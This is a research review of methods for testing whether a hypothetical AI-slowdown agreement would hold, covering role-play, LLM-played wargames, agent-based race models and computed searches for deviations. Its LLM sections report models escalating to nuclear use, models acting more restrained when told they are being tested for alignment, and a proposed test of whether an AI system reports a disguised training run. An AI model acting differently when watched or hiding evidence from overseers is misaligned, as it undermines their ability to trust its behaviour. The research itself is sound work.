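In 2023 the designers added a policy tree, which brings research on how to govern advanced AI into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games that used it, so their finding that government players struggled to invent effective policies may not apply to the newer version. The shortage of agreements may not apply either, if players sometimes failed to agree because they didn't know what a workable treaty would contain. By 2025, the teams could also include OpenAI and DeepSeek. This corrects a weakness the facilitators had noticed, that the game concentrated on very large firms while smaller companies were producing many of the best systems.

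The preprint also lists a forthcoming study by Lara Mani and colleagues on how effective the role-play is for exploring AI futures. The study uses surveys and interviews to examine how the game influences players, which the facilitators had judged only from their own impressions. For testing a scenario, it would be most useful to ask players who broke a treaty whether they thought their real counterparts would have done the same, and whether they would still have broken it if ten more years of the game had remained.

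## Using language models as the players

Intelligence Rising did not settle whether stronger verification would have reduced cheating, and playing enough games with people to find out would take a long time. Language models can play much faster. Chupilkin ran 320 games for *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*. To test whether better inspections would help, a researcher can change one line of the prompt and run every game again. The models also output an explanation for their choices each turn. However, it is hard to know whether a model's choices resemble those of the government or firm it represents.

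### How a simulation works

The simulation is a program that passes text between models. For the ten-year slowdown, it would send one model a prompt describing State B's interests, its past conduct, what it knows this year and how to format its answer. Other models, or copies of the same one, would play State A, the firm and the other actors. Each would reply with private reasoning, a message for the other players and an action. Once all the players had moved, the program would work out the results and tell each player what its actor could have found out. It would then repeat the game, because a single result may be due to chance.

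Rivera and colleagues built an early wargame with language models as the players in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which partly replicated it, describes how one model played eight nations over 14 simulated days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. A language model then wrote an account of the consequences, which went into the next day's prompts. Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for using nuclear weapons.

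A fixed list of moves makes results easy to count, but it excludes any move the designer didn't foresee, such as renting computers in the third country. Free text allows such moves, and another model often rules on them. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes an advantage of this approach: models tend to invent plausible details, which can lead to outcomes that nobody planned. In a stability test, however, covert projects need fixed odds, as in a role-play. Otherwise, if the same model adjudicates and plays both states, any mistake it makes about how easily inspectors find data centres will affect both the players' plans and the rulings, so the game will look consistent despite the error.

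The designer also controls the players' memory, since a model's only record of earlier turns is what the program puts in its prompt. Chupilkin gave each player a record of its own past actions, messages and reasoning. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) let older events fade but kept major betrayals prominent. If State B's prompt leaves out a promise that State A broke in year two, State B can't take it into account when dealing with State A in year five, and reputation will have no effect on the agreement.

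### From early escalation to nuclear crises

All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested escalated at first, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear actions. The model that escalated most was the only one whose developer had not trained it on human ratings of its answers. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

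Payne's own study used newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) as the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next action, announced an intention and secretly chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Its action didn't have to match its announcement. Occasionally an accident replaced its choice with a more violent one, and only the affected player knew it was an accident.

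The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 played very differently in games with a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight games with a deadline, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every deadline game. In one, it showed restraint for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear attack on the last turn. However, each pair of models met only six times, and the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios' stories.

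A player ended up waging all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the accident rule escalated to all-out war. Counting only the outcomes would wrongly attribute those two escalations to GPT-5.2's choices.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Payne suggests that training may make escalation easier to learn than surrender, or that the models treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another possible reason is that every game ended with a winner. Whatever the cause, such players would be poorly suited to testing an agreement that both sides can keep only by occasionally giving way.

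### Whether the players respond to incentives

Chupilkin's games are much simpler. In each period, a player either attacks or does nothing, and the first attack ends the game. The outcomes are ranked as in the prisoner's dilemma, and players normally don't know how many periods there are. GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini each played four versions 20 times each, for a total of 80 games per version.

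| Version | Games that ended in war | Average peaceful periods before a war |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 0.02 |
| Three players | 81.3% | 0.5 |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% | 1.7 |
| Two players who can exchange public messages | 42.5% | 0.03 |

War became more common when there was a third possible attacker or a known end date, much as theory predicts. The messages were not binding, but in a game of unknown length they may lead each player to expect restraint from the other. These effects held within each model, although war was much more common with some models than with others.

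The timing fits the theory less well. Players who reason backwards from a known last period should attack in the first period, yet players who knew when the game would end waited longer on average than those who didn't. The models gave explicit backward-induction arguments in their private reasoning, but they were presumably trained on a great deal of game theory, so their agreement with it may show only that they recognised the problem. A cabinet that has never worked through the argument might behave differently. Another important difference from the slowdown is that victims in the game cannot punish an attack afterwards.

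### A race between AI developers

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play a race between AI companies. In each round, a company either develops safely and advances one step, or develops unsafely, advances one and a half steps and earns a larger immediate reward. After five rounds, the race has a 20% chance of ending at the close of each round, and the company in front when it ends wins 100 points. But the winner may lose everything, and this risk grows with the share of its choices that were unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

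The study compared seven models with the human players in an earlier experiment by Domingos and Han. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, while the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. A scenario author who used one of these models to represent every company could conclude that races are mostly safe or mostly reckless, depending on the model.

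A model's average can also match people's even when its behaviour differs from theirs. The researchers sorted the players' records into eleven common patterns and found people in all of them. Claude Opus 5's records all fell into two patterns, and in each the two companies began by choosing safe development. Repeating a game 100 times with one model is therefore more like asking one person 100 times than asking 100 people. The repeated games could easily miss the unusual government that breaks an agreement most others would keep.

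Some models may not understand the game. When Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models probably do better, but this is easy to check before a game. For the slowdown, the designer could ask State B's player what would happen if inspectors found a covert project, and what the project would be worth at a given detection rate. Asking directly is useful because a player that gets these wrong may still choose moves that look sensible.

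The race includes no agreement that a company could break, so an author can learn more from it about the outside option, an open race, than about whether a state would keep the cap.

### Comparison with human decisions

Giving models and people the same role is a closer test of whether models can stand in for people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) reused four simulations that American universities had run with groups of students. Three were about international tensions over the Arctic, Taiwan and the Middle East, and the fourth was about a wildfire in the United States. Six models received the same briefings as the students and chose from the same lists of economic, security and political actions.

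In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, they matched 16% to 33% of the time. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would have matched 17% to 33% of the time, about as often as the models did in the second round. Simulating an agreement that has to last ten years would give the models many more rounds in which to diverge from human choices. The students are also an imperfect standard, since real officials or another group of students might have chosen differently.

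The models' stated reasons were mostly about cooperation, stability and reducing risk, and rarely about how to defeat an opponent. One of the models was ChatGPT 5.2, a version of the model that used nuclear weapons in all of Payne's deadline games. It is hard to tell from these two studies whether the model is cautious or aggressive, because its behavior depends so much on the game.

### When the rate measures the prompt

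To test whether users without technical training could reduce escalation, Elbaum and Panter reran the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with a small model, Mistral-7B, ten times for each setting. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48%. At the original temperature, adding an instruction to write private thoughts about de-escalation cut the score by 57%. A milder instruction, to think about balancing objectives against the risk of provoking an adversary, cut it by 28%. Each instruction added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

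Elbaum and Panter treat these results as reassuring because they suggest that users can control a model's tendency to escalate. For a stability test, the results are a warning, because the amount of escalation changed while the nations' options and what they could gain or lose stayed the same. The study used only one model, and asking it to consider de-escalation was bound to have some effect, but other experiments have found similarly large changes.

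In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompts varied the chance of success, domestic support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost, for a total of 12,800 judgments. For half of the judgments, the prompt began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", which made all 20 models less willing to go to war. The chance of success had the largest effect for 17 models without this sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 models when it was included.

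The choice of model matters too. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with three models and counted how often each chose to strike civilian targets.

| What changed | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature lowered from 1 to 0.01 (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score | 6.37 to 3.33 |
| Instruction to think about de-escalation (Elbaum and Panter) | Average escalation score | 6.37 to 2.76 |
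| One sentence about an alignment test (Chupilkin) | Willingness to start a war, out of 100 | 20.7 to 7.3 |
| Gemini-2.5 replaced by LLaMA-3.1 (Drinkall) | Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 to 3.47 |

Suppose State B starts a covert project in 30% of simulated slowdowns. Given results like these, the figure may reflect the prompt, the temperature and the model more than it reflects State B. An author who reports it should also report results from several models and differently worded prompts. Swapping the countries' names is one useful variation. Elbaum and Panter describe a study by Jensen and colleagues in which models were most aggressive when playing the United States or the United Kingdom. The prompt also shouldn't mention that the game tests whether the agreement holds, since the players may then try to pass.

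Comparing rates is safer than relying on a single one. If State B cheats less often as the detection rate rises from 5% to 80%, whichever model plays it, the players are at least responding to the incentive. But they may not respond to it. Under one description of the race, the Qwen model tested by Pham and colleagues never chose unsafe development, whether the maximum risk was 10% or 90%. In races with three to five companies, GPT-5-nano chose unsafe development more often when it was last than when it was leading, but the pattern reversed when the prompt gave it the persona of a keen gambler. A finding about whether companies that fall behind take more risks could therefore depend on how the designer described their executives.

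### Games that mix people and models

People can play alongside models or against them. The 2024 paper *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* introduced Snow Globe, software from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit technology investor that works with American intelligence agencies. People, models or both can handle each stage, from writing the scenario to analysing the game. One of Snow Globe's first simulations was a tabletop exercise about responding to an AI incident.

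Brennan and colleagues describe a game that In-Q-Tel ran with the CIA in April 2025. Six people worked out a response to a geopolitical crisis, each helped by an AI assistant with a persona such as Pacifist, Aggressor or Tactician. Three-quarters of those who answered a survey said their assistant had suggested a course of action they hadn't considered. This is encouraging for anyone looking for overlooked moves, but the figure may rest on only four people, since three-quarters of six is not a whole number and so not everyone can have answered.

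Models did not always follow their personas. In earlier tests, Mistral 7B often favoured negotiation even when this was out of character. Yet a model from the same family produced the escalation that Elbaum and Panter set out to reduce, which also suggests that the game itself strongly affects how models behave.

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes another mixed game, held in November 2025, in which ChatGPT played Russia against 15 NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives. The exercise was a single game of five turns. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. ChatGPT kept up pressure without starting open conflict. When Norway tried to board the platform, ChatGPT blocked the approach with armed coast guard ships, complained to the United Nations, banned Arctic oil exports and released staged footage of the boarding.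 The human players disagreed about whether to press on or hold back.

The attachés and outside specialists on Russia found this coherent and recognisable, but too rational. ChatGPT never made a direct nuclear threat or reacted out of proportion. Wolfe says this was probably because the prompt penalised escalation and because such models tend towards measured, consensus-style answers. The prompt also contained nothing about Vladimir Putin's temperament. Counting the nuclear threats in this game would largely measure the penalty the organisers wrote into the prompt.

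### Finding moves and estimating frequencies

The staged footage is still useful to NATO planners, who can ask whether Russia could do it and what it would gain. The answers don't depend on why ChatGPT suggested it. The same applies to GPT-5.2's 18 turns of restraint in Payne's game. In the slowdown scenario, a similar strategy would be for State B to welcome every inspection for several years, wait for State A to relax its surveillance, and only then start a covert project. An auditor can add this to State B's alternatives and work out how far the chance of detection would have to fall before State B would gain from it. The check takes only some time, and it finds a profitable deviation if people who know State B conclude that it would gain.

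The designer can look for such moves by letting the players answer in free text, setting a high temperature, using several models, and telling the players to look for ways to cheat. These choices would ruin an estimate of how often State B would cheat. An author who wants that estimate, or wants to estimate the payoffs of a formal game from many runs, needs evidence that the models choose as the actor would. Past crises offer only limited evidence, because a model may have read how they ended. Decisions that governments made after the model was trained would be a better test.

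The models' explanations need similar caution. They can suggest why a move might work, but Chupilkin cites research showing that models sometimes leave out cues that affected their answers. In Wolfe's game, ChatGPT tended to explain what a move achieved rather than why it was better than the alternatives. An auditor should therefore judge a suggested deviation by its payoffs, not by how persuasively the model argued for it.

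### When the actor is an AI system

A model playing State B has to imagine how a government would behave. It is much closer to its role when it plays the AI system that does the firm's safety research and screens its logs. A person whose card reads "power-seeking" has to imagine being such a system, and may overlook moves that would be easy for software.

Much of this advantage disappears if the model gets the same card. It will probably draw on the many stories in which AI systems deceive their makers, and its behaviour will reflect its idea of how such a character should act. A better test gives the model the system's job without a character. The designer could hide evidence of a disguised training run in a set of logs, have the firm's managers hint that they would rather not hear about such things, and see whether the model reports the evidence.

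If the model stays silent, the author has to explain why the system in the story would speak up. An honest report is weaker evidence that the system would be honest, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A single sentence made all 20 of Chupilkin's models more restrained, although he doesn't treat this as proof of deception. The system in a scenario may also be more capable than any model available to play it, and its developer may have trained it differently. Behaviour varied widely in Pham and colleagues' race, which is another reason to try models from several developers, unless the author can say which developer's model the firm would use.

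## Agent-based models and the computed search for deviations

When a language model plays State B, it is hard to tell whether a move came from the state's incentives or from the model's training and prompt. An agent-based model avoids this problem. It is a computer simulation in which many decision-makers interact by following stated rules, so a researcher can trace every move to a rule. But the agents can do only what those rules allow.

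### Developers that copy success

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a population of developers, 100 in most of their examples, who race to be first with a powerful AI system. The model has five parts:

1. Each developer has a strategy. Some take safety precautions in every round, some never do, and some start safely and then copy their rival's last move.
2. Developers race in pairs. A safe developer needs *W* rounds to finish and pays a cost *c* in each. An unsafe one avoids the cost and works *s* times as fast.
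3. In each round, the two share a market benefit *b* in proportion to their speed. The first to finish wins a much larger prize *B*, which they split if they tie. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned.
4. Developers then compare results, and one may adopt another's strategy. The chance is 1/(1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much better the other did and β sets how strongly success attracts imitators. With β at 0.1, a developer copies one that did 10 points better 73% of the time, and one that did 10 points worse 27% of the time. Occasionally a developer tries a strategy at random.
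5. The outcome is the share of time that the population spends following each strategy.

The rules are simple enough that Han and colleagues can calculate these shares without simulating every race. In one of their examples, *b* is 4, *c* is 1, *s* is 1.5, *W* is 100 and *B* is 10,000. If the risk of disaster is 60%, a developer's average payoff per round is:

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
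|---|---|---|
| **Developer is safe** | 51 | 0.6 |
| **Developer is unsafe** | 61 | 31 |

Two safe developers split the prize, so each gets 50 points a round, plus 1 from the market after paying for safety. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize and needs only two-thirds of the time, so the prize is worth 150 points a round. It also earns 2.4 from the market. But it has only a 40% chance of keeping these gains, so its expected payoff is 61 points a round, compared with 51 for each of two safe developers. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and unsafe conduct takes over.

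More generally, when the prize is large, the race is short and the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*) (33% to 78% in this example), unsafe conduct spreads even though it leaves the developers worse off as a group. Above that range, safe conduct spreads by itself because disaster is so likely. Below it, the developers do better on average if all of them are unsafe.

The upper part of the range should worry scenario authors, because unsafe conduct spreads there even though mutual safety is an equilibrium. At a risk of 70%, two safe developers get 51 each, while an unsafe developer gets only about 46 against a safe rival, so neither gains by switching to unsafe conduct. But a developer that meets safe and unsafe rivals equally often averages 34 by being unsafe and 26 by being safe, so more developers copy the unsafe strategy than the safe one.

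Reciprocating, which means starting safely and then copying the rival, doesn't help in a short race because the unsafe developer's early lead is enough to win the prize. It helps when the race is so long that everyday market benefits outweigh the prize. In these long races, safe and reciprocating developers take over at the same 60% risk.

### Sanctions in the model

The simplest sanction is to confiscate a round's earnings from any developer caught being unsafe. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) finds that this doesn't change the results in a short race. In the example, the developer would lose at most 2.4 points in a round, while the prize is worth 150.

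Slowing the offender works better. Han and colleagues add developers that always act safely and slow down unsafe rivals as punishment, which also slows the punishers somewhat. Across the whole 33% to 78% range, safe conduct is more likely to spread if the punishment stops the rival completely, even if it stops the punisher too. With milder punishment, the population can cycle. Punishers displace unsafe developers, but once everyone is safe, punishers earn no more than safe developers that never punish, so their numbers can fall and unsafe developers can return. An agreement might similarly lose its enforcers after years without a breach.

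Highly effective punishment also suppresses unsafe conduct when the risk is below 33%, which Han and colleagues call over-regulation. Rewarding safe rivals with extra speed avoids this, but it usually reduces unsafe conduct less where it needs reducing. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that punishing only developers that have broken a voluntary safety commitment greatly reduces unsafe conduct in the middle range without over-regulating below it.

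What counts as "over-regulation" depends on whose losses are included. Social welfare in the model is the developers' average payoff, which excludes harm to people outside the race. If a disaster could harm everyone, society might want safe development at risks far below 33%.

The copying rule is also open to doubt. Pham and colleagues describe an evolutionary model's predictions for the race that people played in Domingos and Han's experiment. When the maximum risk is 60%, the model predicts that the most common strategy is to start unsafely and then copy the rival, so two such players would never choose safety. At 90%, the most common strategy is to start safely and then copy, so two such players would always choose safety. The human players did not switch in this way, and the planned comparison of the two risk levels found no clear difference in their behaviour.

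These models suit an industry, where safety practices could plausibly spread by imitation, better than a treaty between two states, which have no population of similar states to learn from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, notes that most existing models assume a winner-takes-all race and leave out users, institutions and social pressure. The simulated developers sometimes experiment, but only with strategies the researcher has supplied, so a model of this kind can show which known deviation would spread but can't find a new one.

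### Estimating an actor's regret

Empirical game-theoretic analysis combines simulation with a search for better strategies. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey two decades of this work, most of it on auctions, financial markets, recreational games and cyber-security. They consider agent-based modelling too flexible by itself, because a simulation can produce a huge range of outcomes if its agents may behave in any way. Their method narrows the range by determining which behaviour would be rational.

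The analyst first writes a simulator. For the ten-year slowdown, it would take one strategy for each actor, play out the ten years with chance events such as inspections and breakthroughs, and report what each actor gained. The analyst then chooses some candidate strategies, simulates combinations of them many times, and enters the average payoffs in a table. From the table, the analyst can calculate each actor's regret, which is the most it could gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs:

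regret = best payoff available while the others follow the script − payoff from following the script

The script itself counts as one of the available strategies, so regret is never negative. If every actor's regret is zero, the script is an equilibrium among the strategies in the table. A regret of 2 means that the actor could gain up to 2 points by deviating from the script. An author might accept that if leaving the agreement has drawbacks that are not included in the simulator.

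Checking a script takes far less computing than solving the entire game. If the slowdown's six actors have five strategies each, there are 15,625 combinations. To calculate every actor's regret, the analyst needs only the script and the 24 combinations in which a single actor departs from it.

Suppose State B averages 60 points over 40 runs in which it complies, and 66 over 40 runs in which it secretly rents computing power in the third country. Its estimated regret from complying is 6 points. But scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 20, so the difference has a standard error of √(20²/40 + 20²/40), or about 4.5, and a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 15. The analyst therefore can't yet tell whether renting raises State B's score. If the true difference is 6, about 175 runs of each strategy would give an 80% chance of detecting it.

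Testing many options makes false alarms more likely. If 20 deviations are all exactly as good as complying, and each has a 5% chance of looking significantly better by luck, the chance that at least one does is about 64% if the comparisons are independent. Wellman and colleagues show a related problem using 100 randomly generated auction games. With 100 runs per combination of strategies, they found many equilibria that were not equilibria of the true game. These steadily disappeared as the number of runs rose to 1,000. Before reporting a deviation, an analyst should at least test the best-looking option again on fresh runs.

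More runs can take a lot of computing time. In one supply-chain game that Wellman and colleagues describe, each run took seven hours. Adjusting for luck in customer demand cut the number of runs researchers needed by up to half. In the slowdown, an analyst could similarly adjust for whether State B's engineers happened to make an early breakthrough.

### Adding the best new strategy

So far the analyst has had to think of each deviation. Software can search for them instead, for example by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its play through trial and error. The program plays State B against actors that follow the script, and the analyst adds the best strategy it finds to the table. The following example of such a search uses invented payoffs, each averaged over 400 runs. Complying is worth 60, and each difference between payoffs has a standard error of about 1.4.

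| Strategy added for State B | Payoff | Regret of complying |
|---|---|---|
| Disguise a large training run as several small ones | 52 | 0 |
| Rent computing power in the third country from the start | 64 | 4 |
| Comply for four years, then rent once surveillance has relaxed | 69 | 9 |

If the analyst had stopped after the first row, the slowdown would have looked stable. Apart from sampling error, adding strategies to the search cannot lower the regret of a fixed script, so a short search tends to make a scenario look more stable than it is.

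An established deviation shows that the script has failed, but the analyst may still want to know where the actors would settle. State A would respond to State B's renting, and State B would respond in turn. The analyst adds the deviation to the game, finds an equilibrium, looks for each actor's best response to it, adds those responses and repeats until new responses bring only small gains. Lanctot and colleagues introduced a widely used version of this procedure, called policy-space response oracles, in 2017.

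The procedure can move further from the answer before reaching it. Wellman and colleagues give an example with two players and four strategies. If the analyst adds the strategies one at a time in a particular order and solves the game after each addition, the solutions' regret, measured against all four strategies, is 3, then 4, then 5, and finally 0. Similar results from two successive rounds are therefore a poor reason to stop.

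An ordinary payoff table also can't show whether a threat is credible if the script never tests it. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) describes a version that stores the simulated game as a tree. The tree keeps the order of moves, so an analyst can apply stricter tests of the kind Selten proposed. To detect a deal between State A's security agency and the firm, the analyst would have to let the program control both, because regret measures only one actor's deviation at a time.

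The same method can test changes to the rules. After a tournament in which software traders had bought far too many supplies, Vorobeychik and colleagues simulated the game with different storage costs and worked out the equilibria for each. Higher costs reduced the buying, but no cost they considered reasonable solved the problem. Someone writing the slowdown scenario could vary the inspectors' budget in the same way, and might also find that no affordable budget is enough.

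### When the search finds nothing

A search that finds no profitable deviation shows only that none of the strategies it tried was better for the actor under the simulator's rules. If the simulator has no third country, the program can't discover the option of renting there. If the author has set the chance of detection at 30%, State B's compliance depends on that figure, however many times the analyst runs the simulation. The search may also miss a good strategy that the simulator allows.

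The search can find a deviation that works only because the simulator is flawed. Suppose the simulator checks for covert projects only at the end of each year. The program may learn to shut its project down every December, which would not fool real inspectors, who can arrive in June. Someone who knows how inspections work has to read the winning strategy before the author rewrites the scenario.

No arXiv paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to apply agent-based modelling or a computed search for deviations to a published AI scenario or a proposed AI treaty. Gan comes closest, but he analytically solves a game with few moves about a pause like Plan A's. His underlying model of computing power, capability and safety research could serve as part of a simulator. It fixes how the follower's computing power grows, although the result is sensitive to this growth. A follower that is six months behind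 but has as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A computed search could let the follower choose how quickly to accumulate chips and when to break out, and then measure how much it would gain.

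## How far a wargame's result can be trusted

A result from a computed search depends on the simulator's rules, which anyone can read. A wargame's result depends on the people who played it, so it is harder to know what it means for anyone else. Suppose that people playing the ten-year slowdown discover a new way around the cap. State B gets the inspectors to approve a huge computation for weather forecasting, then uses most of it to train an AI model. Someone reading about the game might conclude that:

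- the move exists, and the scenario's author had overlooked it;
- people in State B's position tend to make it;
- the real State B will make it.

A single game can show that State B could hide a training run behind a forecasting run, as long as engineers confirm that this is technically possible. To show that people tend to make this move, organisers need many groups to play under similar conditions. To predict that the real State B will make it, they also need evidence that the players decide as State B's leaders would.

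The economist Thomas Schelling, who designed crisis games for American officials during the Cold War, argued for playing them on the grounds that nobody, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him", in a 1987 essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling* (2020). An author who rereads a scenario has the same blind spots each time, but other people have different ones, which is a good reason to use games to look for overlooked moves. A move that surprised the author isn't necessarily common, though, and State B's leaders may not think of it. The players have blind spots too, so even a long series of games may miss something.

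### Role-play as a forecasting method

The most direct evidence on prediction comes from real conflicts whose outcomes the researchers already knew. Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting the decisions made in six such conflicts. Participants received a description of a conflict and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one actually made.

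Twenty-one game theorists made 99 forecasts in their own time. Another 290 people, with no special knowledge of such conflicts, made 207 forecasts using their own judgement. For the role-plays, 933 people, mostly university students, formed 158 groups, and each group acted out a conflict, usually for an hour or less. The group's decision counted as its forecast. If a group ran out of time, its members wrote down what they thought it would have decided. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision.

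| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand government support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| A company proposes a distribution deal | 33 | 5 | 31 | 75 |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25 | 27 | 29 | 60 |
| A steel company considers new plants | 33 | 29 | 22 | 59 |
| A drug company's board decides what to do about a disputed drug | 20 | 34 | 84 | 76 |
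| Nurses strike over pay | 33 | 68 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 27 | 28 | 37 | 64 |

Role-play did better than the game theorists in five of the six conflicts. The exception was the drug company, where the board decided alone and its customers had no part in the discussion. Without that conflict, game theorists scored 28% and unaided students 27%, according to *Role Play Works*, a later account of the same research. Role-play averaged 61% across the remaining five. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, reported similar results for eight conflicts: 31% for game theorists, 32% for unaided students and 62% for role-play groups. Five of the eight came from earlier research, so this is only partly independent confirmation.

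Acting out a role may help because it changes how people read the facts. Green cites an experiment by Babcock and colleagues (1995) in which participants read identical papers about a legal dispute and estimated a fair judgement. Their estimates differed depending on whether they expected to represent the complainant or the defendant. Real negotiators presumably have the same bias, and role-players can reproduce it without trying. In the slowdown, State A's players might take an ambiguous inspection report as proof of cheating while State B's players see an obvious misunderstanding. An analyst who considers both sides calmly could miss how quickly the two states would start to quarrel.

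### Objections to the forecasting studies

The 158 role-plays covered only six conflicts, and 83 were about the drug company. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 82% across conflicts, and an author can't tell in advance where a new one would fall. Accuracy was lowest for the artists' protest, in which the government gave in completely. Only four of 14 groups predicted this, although nine others chose something similar. Role-play may therefore be less reliable when the real actor does something extreme.

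None of the six conflicts was between states, and none tested whether the parties would keep an agreement for years when they could cheat in secret. According to *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment* (2020), role-playing predicts best when two parties in conflict respond to large changes. That is more encouraging for a game about whether two states would sign an agreement after a frightening accident than for one about whether they would still be keeping it eight years later. Participants chose their decisions from a list, so the studies did not test whether role-players think of new moves.

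The comparison is weak evidence about formal models such as Gan's. Five economics students read the game theorists' explanations and rated how far they had applied game theory, giving an average score of 2.2 out of 10. The game theorists spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict, but their explanations were usually brief and showed little formal analysis. Green intended to test what game theorists do when faced with a practical forecasting problem, and found that neither more experience nor more time on the task made them noticeably more accurate. But only 21 of the 558 people he approached returned a completed questionnaire, and others might have done better.

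J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, had collected the role-play results for four of the six conflicts before Green began. He says in his commentary, *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, that the study's biases favoured game theory, so role-play's true advantage is probably larger. Several other commentators raised concerns, but Green (2002) replied in *Embroiled in a conflict* that these did not undermine his preference for role-play. Both men had already argued for the method, so a replication by sceptics would be more persuasive than their defences of it.

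The studies give a scenario's author reason to take a role-play's outcome more seriously than an opinion formed without one, but not to treat that outcome as 62% likely.

### Wargames as experiments

In an alternative conditions game, similar groups face crises that differ in one respect. The game becomes an experiment if the organisers assign the groups to the crises at random. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports such an experiment with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team played the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had taken over a border region. In a second scenario, the neighbour invaded and prepared its nuclear forces.

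Some teams learned that they had a cyber exploit that could cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an uncertain length of time. Some learned that the neighbour had such an exploit against them. For the other teams, either both sides had an exploit or neither did.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
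|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

In the game, vulnerability mostly made teams more cautious, although much of the earlier literature predicted that vulnerable states would strike first out of fear. The exploit made teams bolder. Assuming the four groups were about equal in size, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had an exploit. Luck alone would produce a split this lopsided less than 1% of the time. But the difference between 21% and 11% amounts to about three teams and could easily be luck.

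Random assignment supports the conclusion that the exploit caused the difference, but 21% is not an estimate of how often a real cabinet would use nuclear weapons. The teams also had no opponent, and each wrote only one response per scenario. This made their decisions easy to compare but didn't show whether the neighbour's reaction would have made those decisions a mistake.

The same design could test whether better inspections reduce cheating in the slowdown. Suppose 60% of groups would cheat if inspectors caught one covert project in ten, and 30% would cheat if inspectors caught three in ten. Researchers would need about 42 groups in each condition, or about 420 people with five players per group, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller series of games can still reveal new moves, but it can easily miss even a large effect.

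Surveys are cheaper than wargames and may give a different answer. Andrew Reddie and his co-authors built SIGNAL, an experimental wargame, to study whether nuclear weapons with tailored, more limited effects make escalation more likely. In *Evidence of the unthinkable*, a survey suggested that these weapons do, but the effect was smaller in the wargame. Such differences may arise because players pay more attention. Schneider and colleagues found that 97.5% of players in an online version of their game answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73% of people who read the same material in a survey. A poll asking experts whether State B would cheat might therefore measure their first reaction to a summary.

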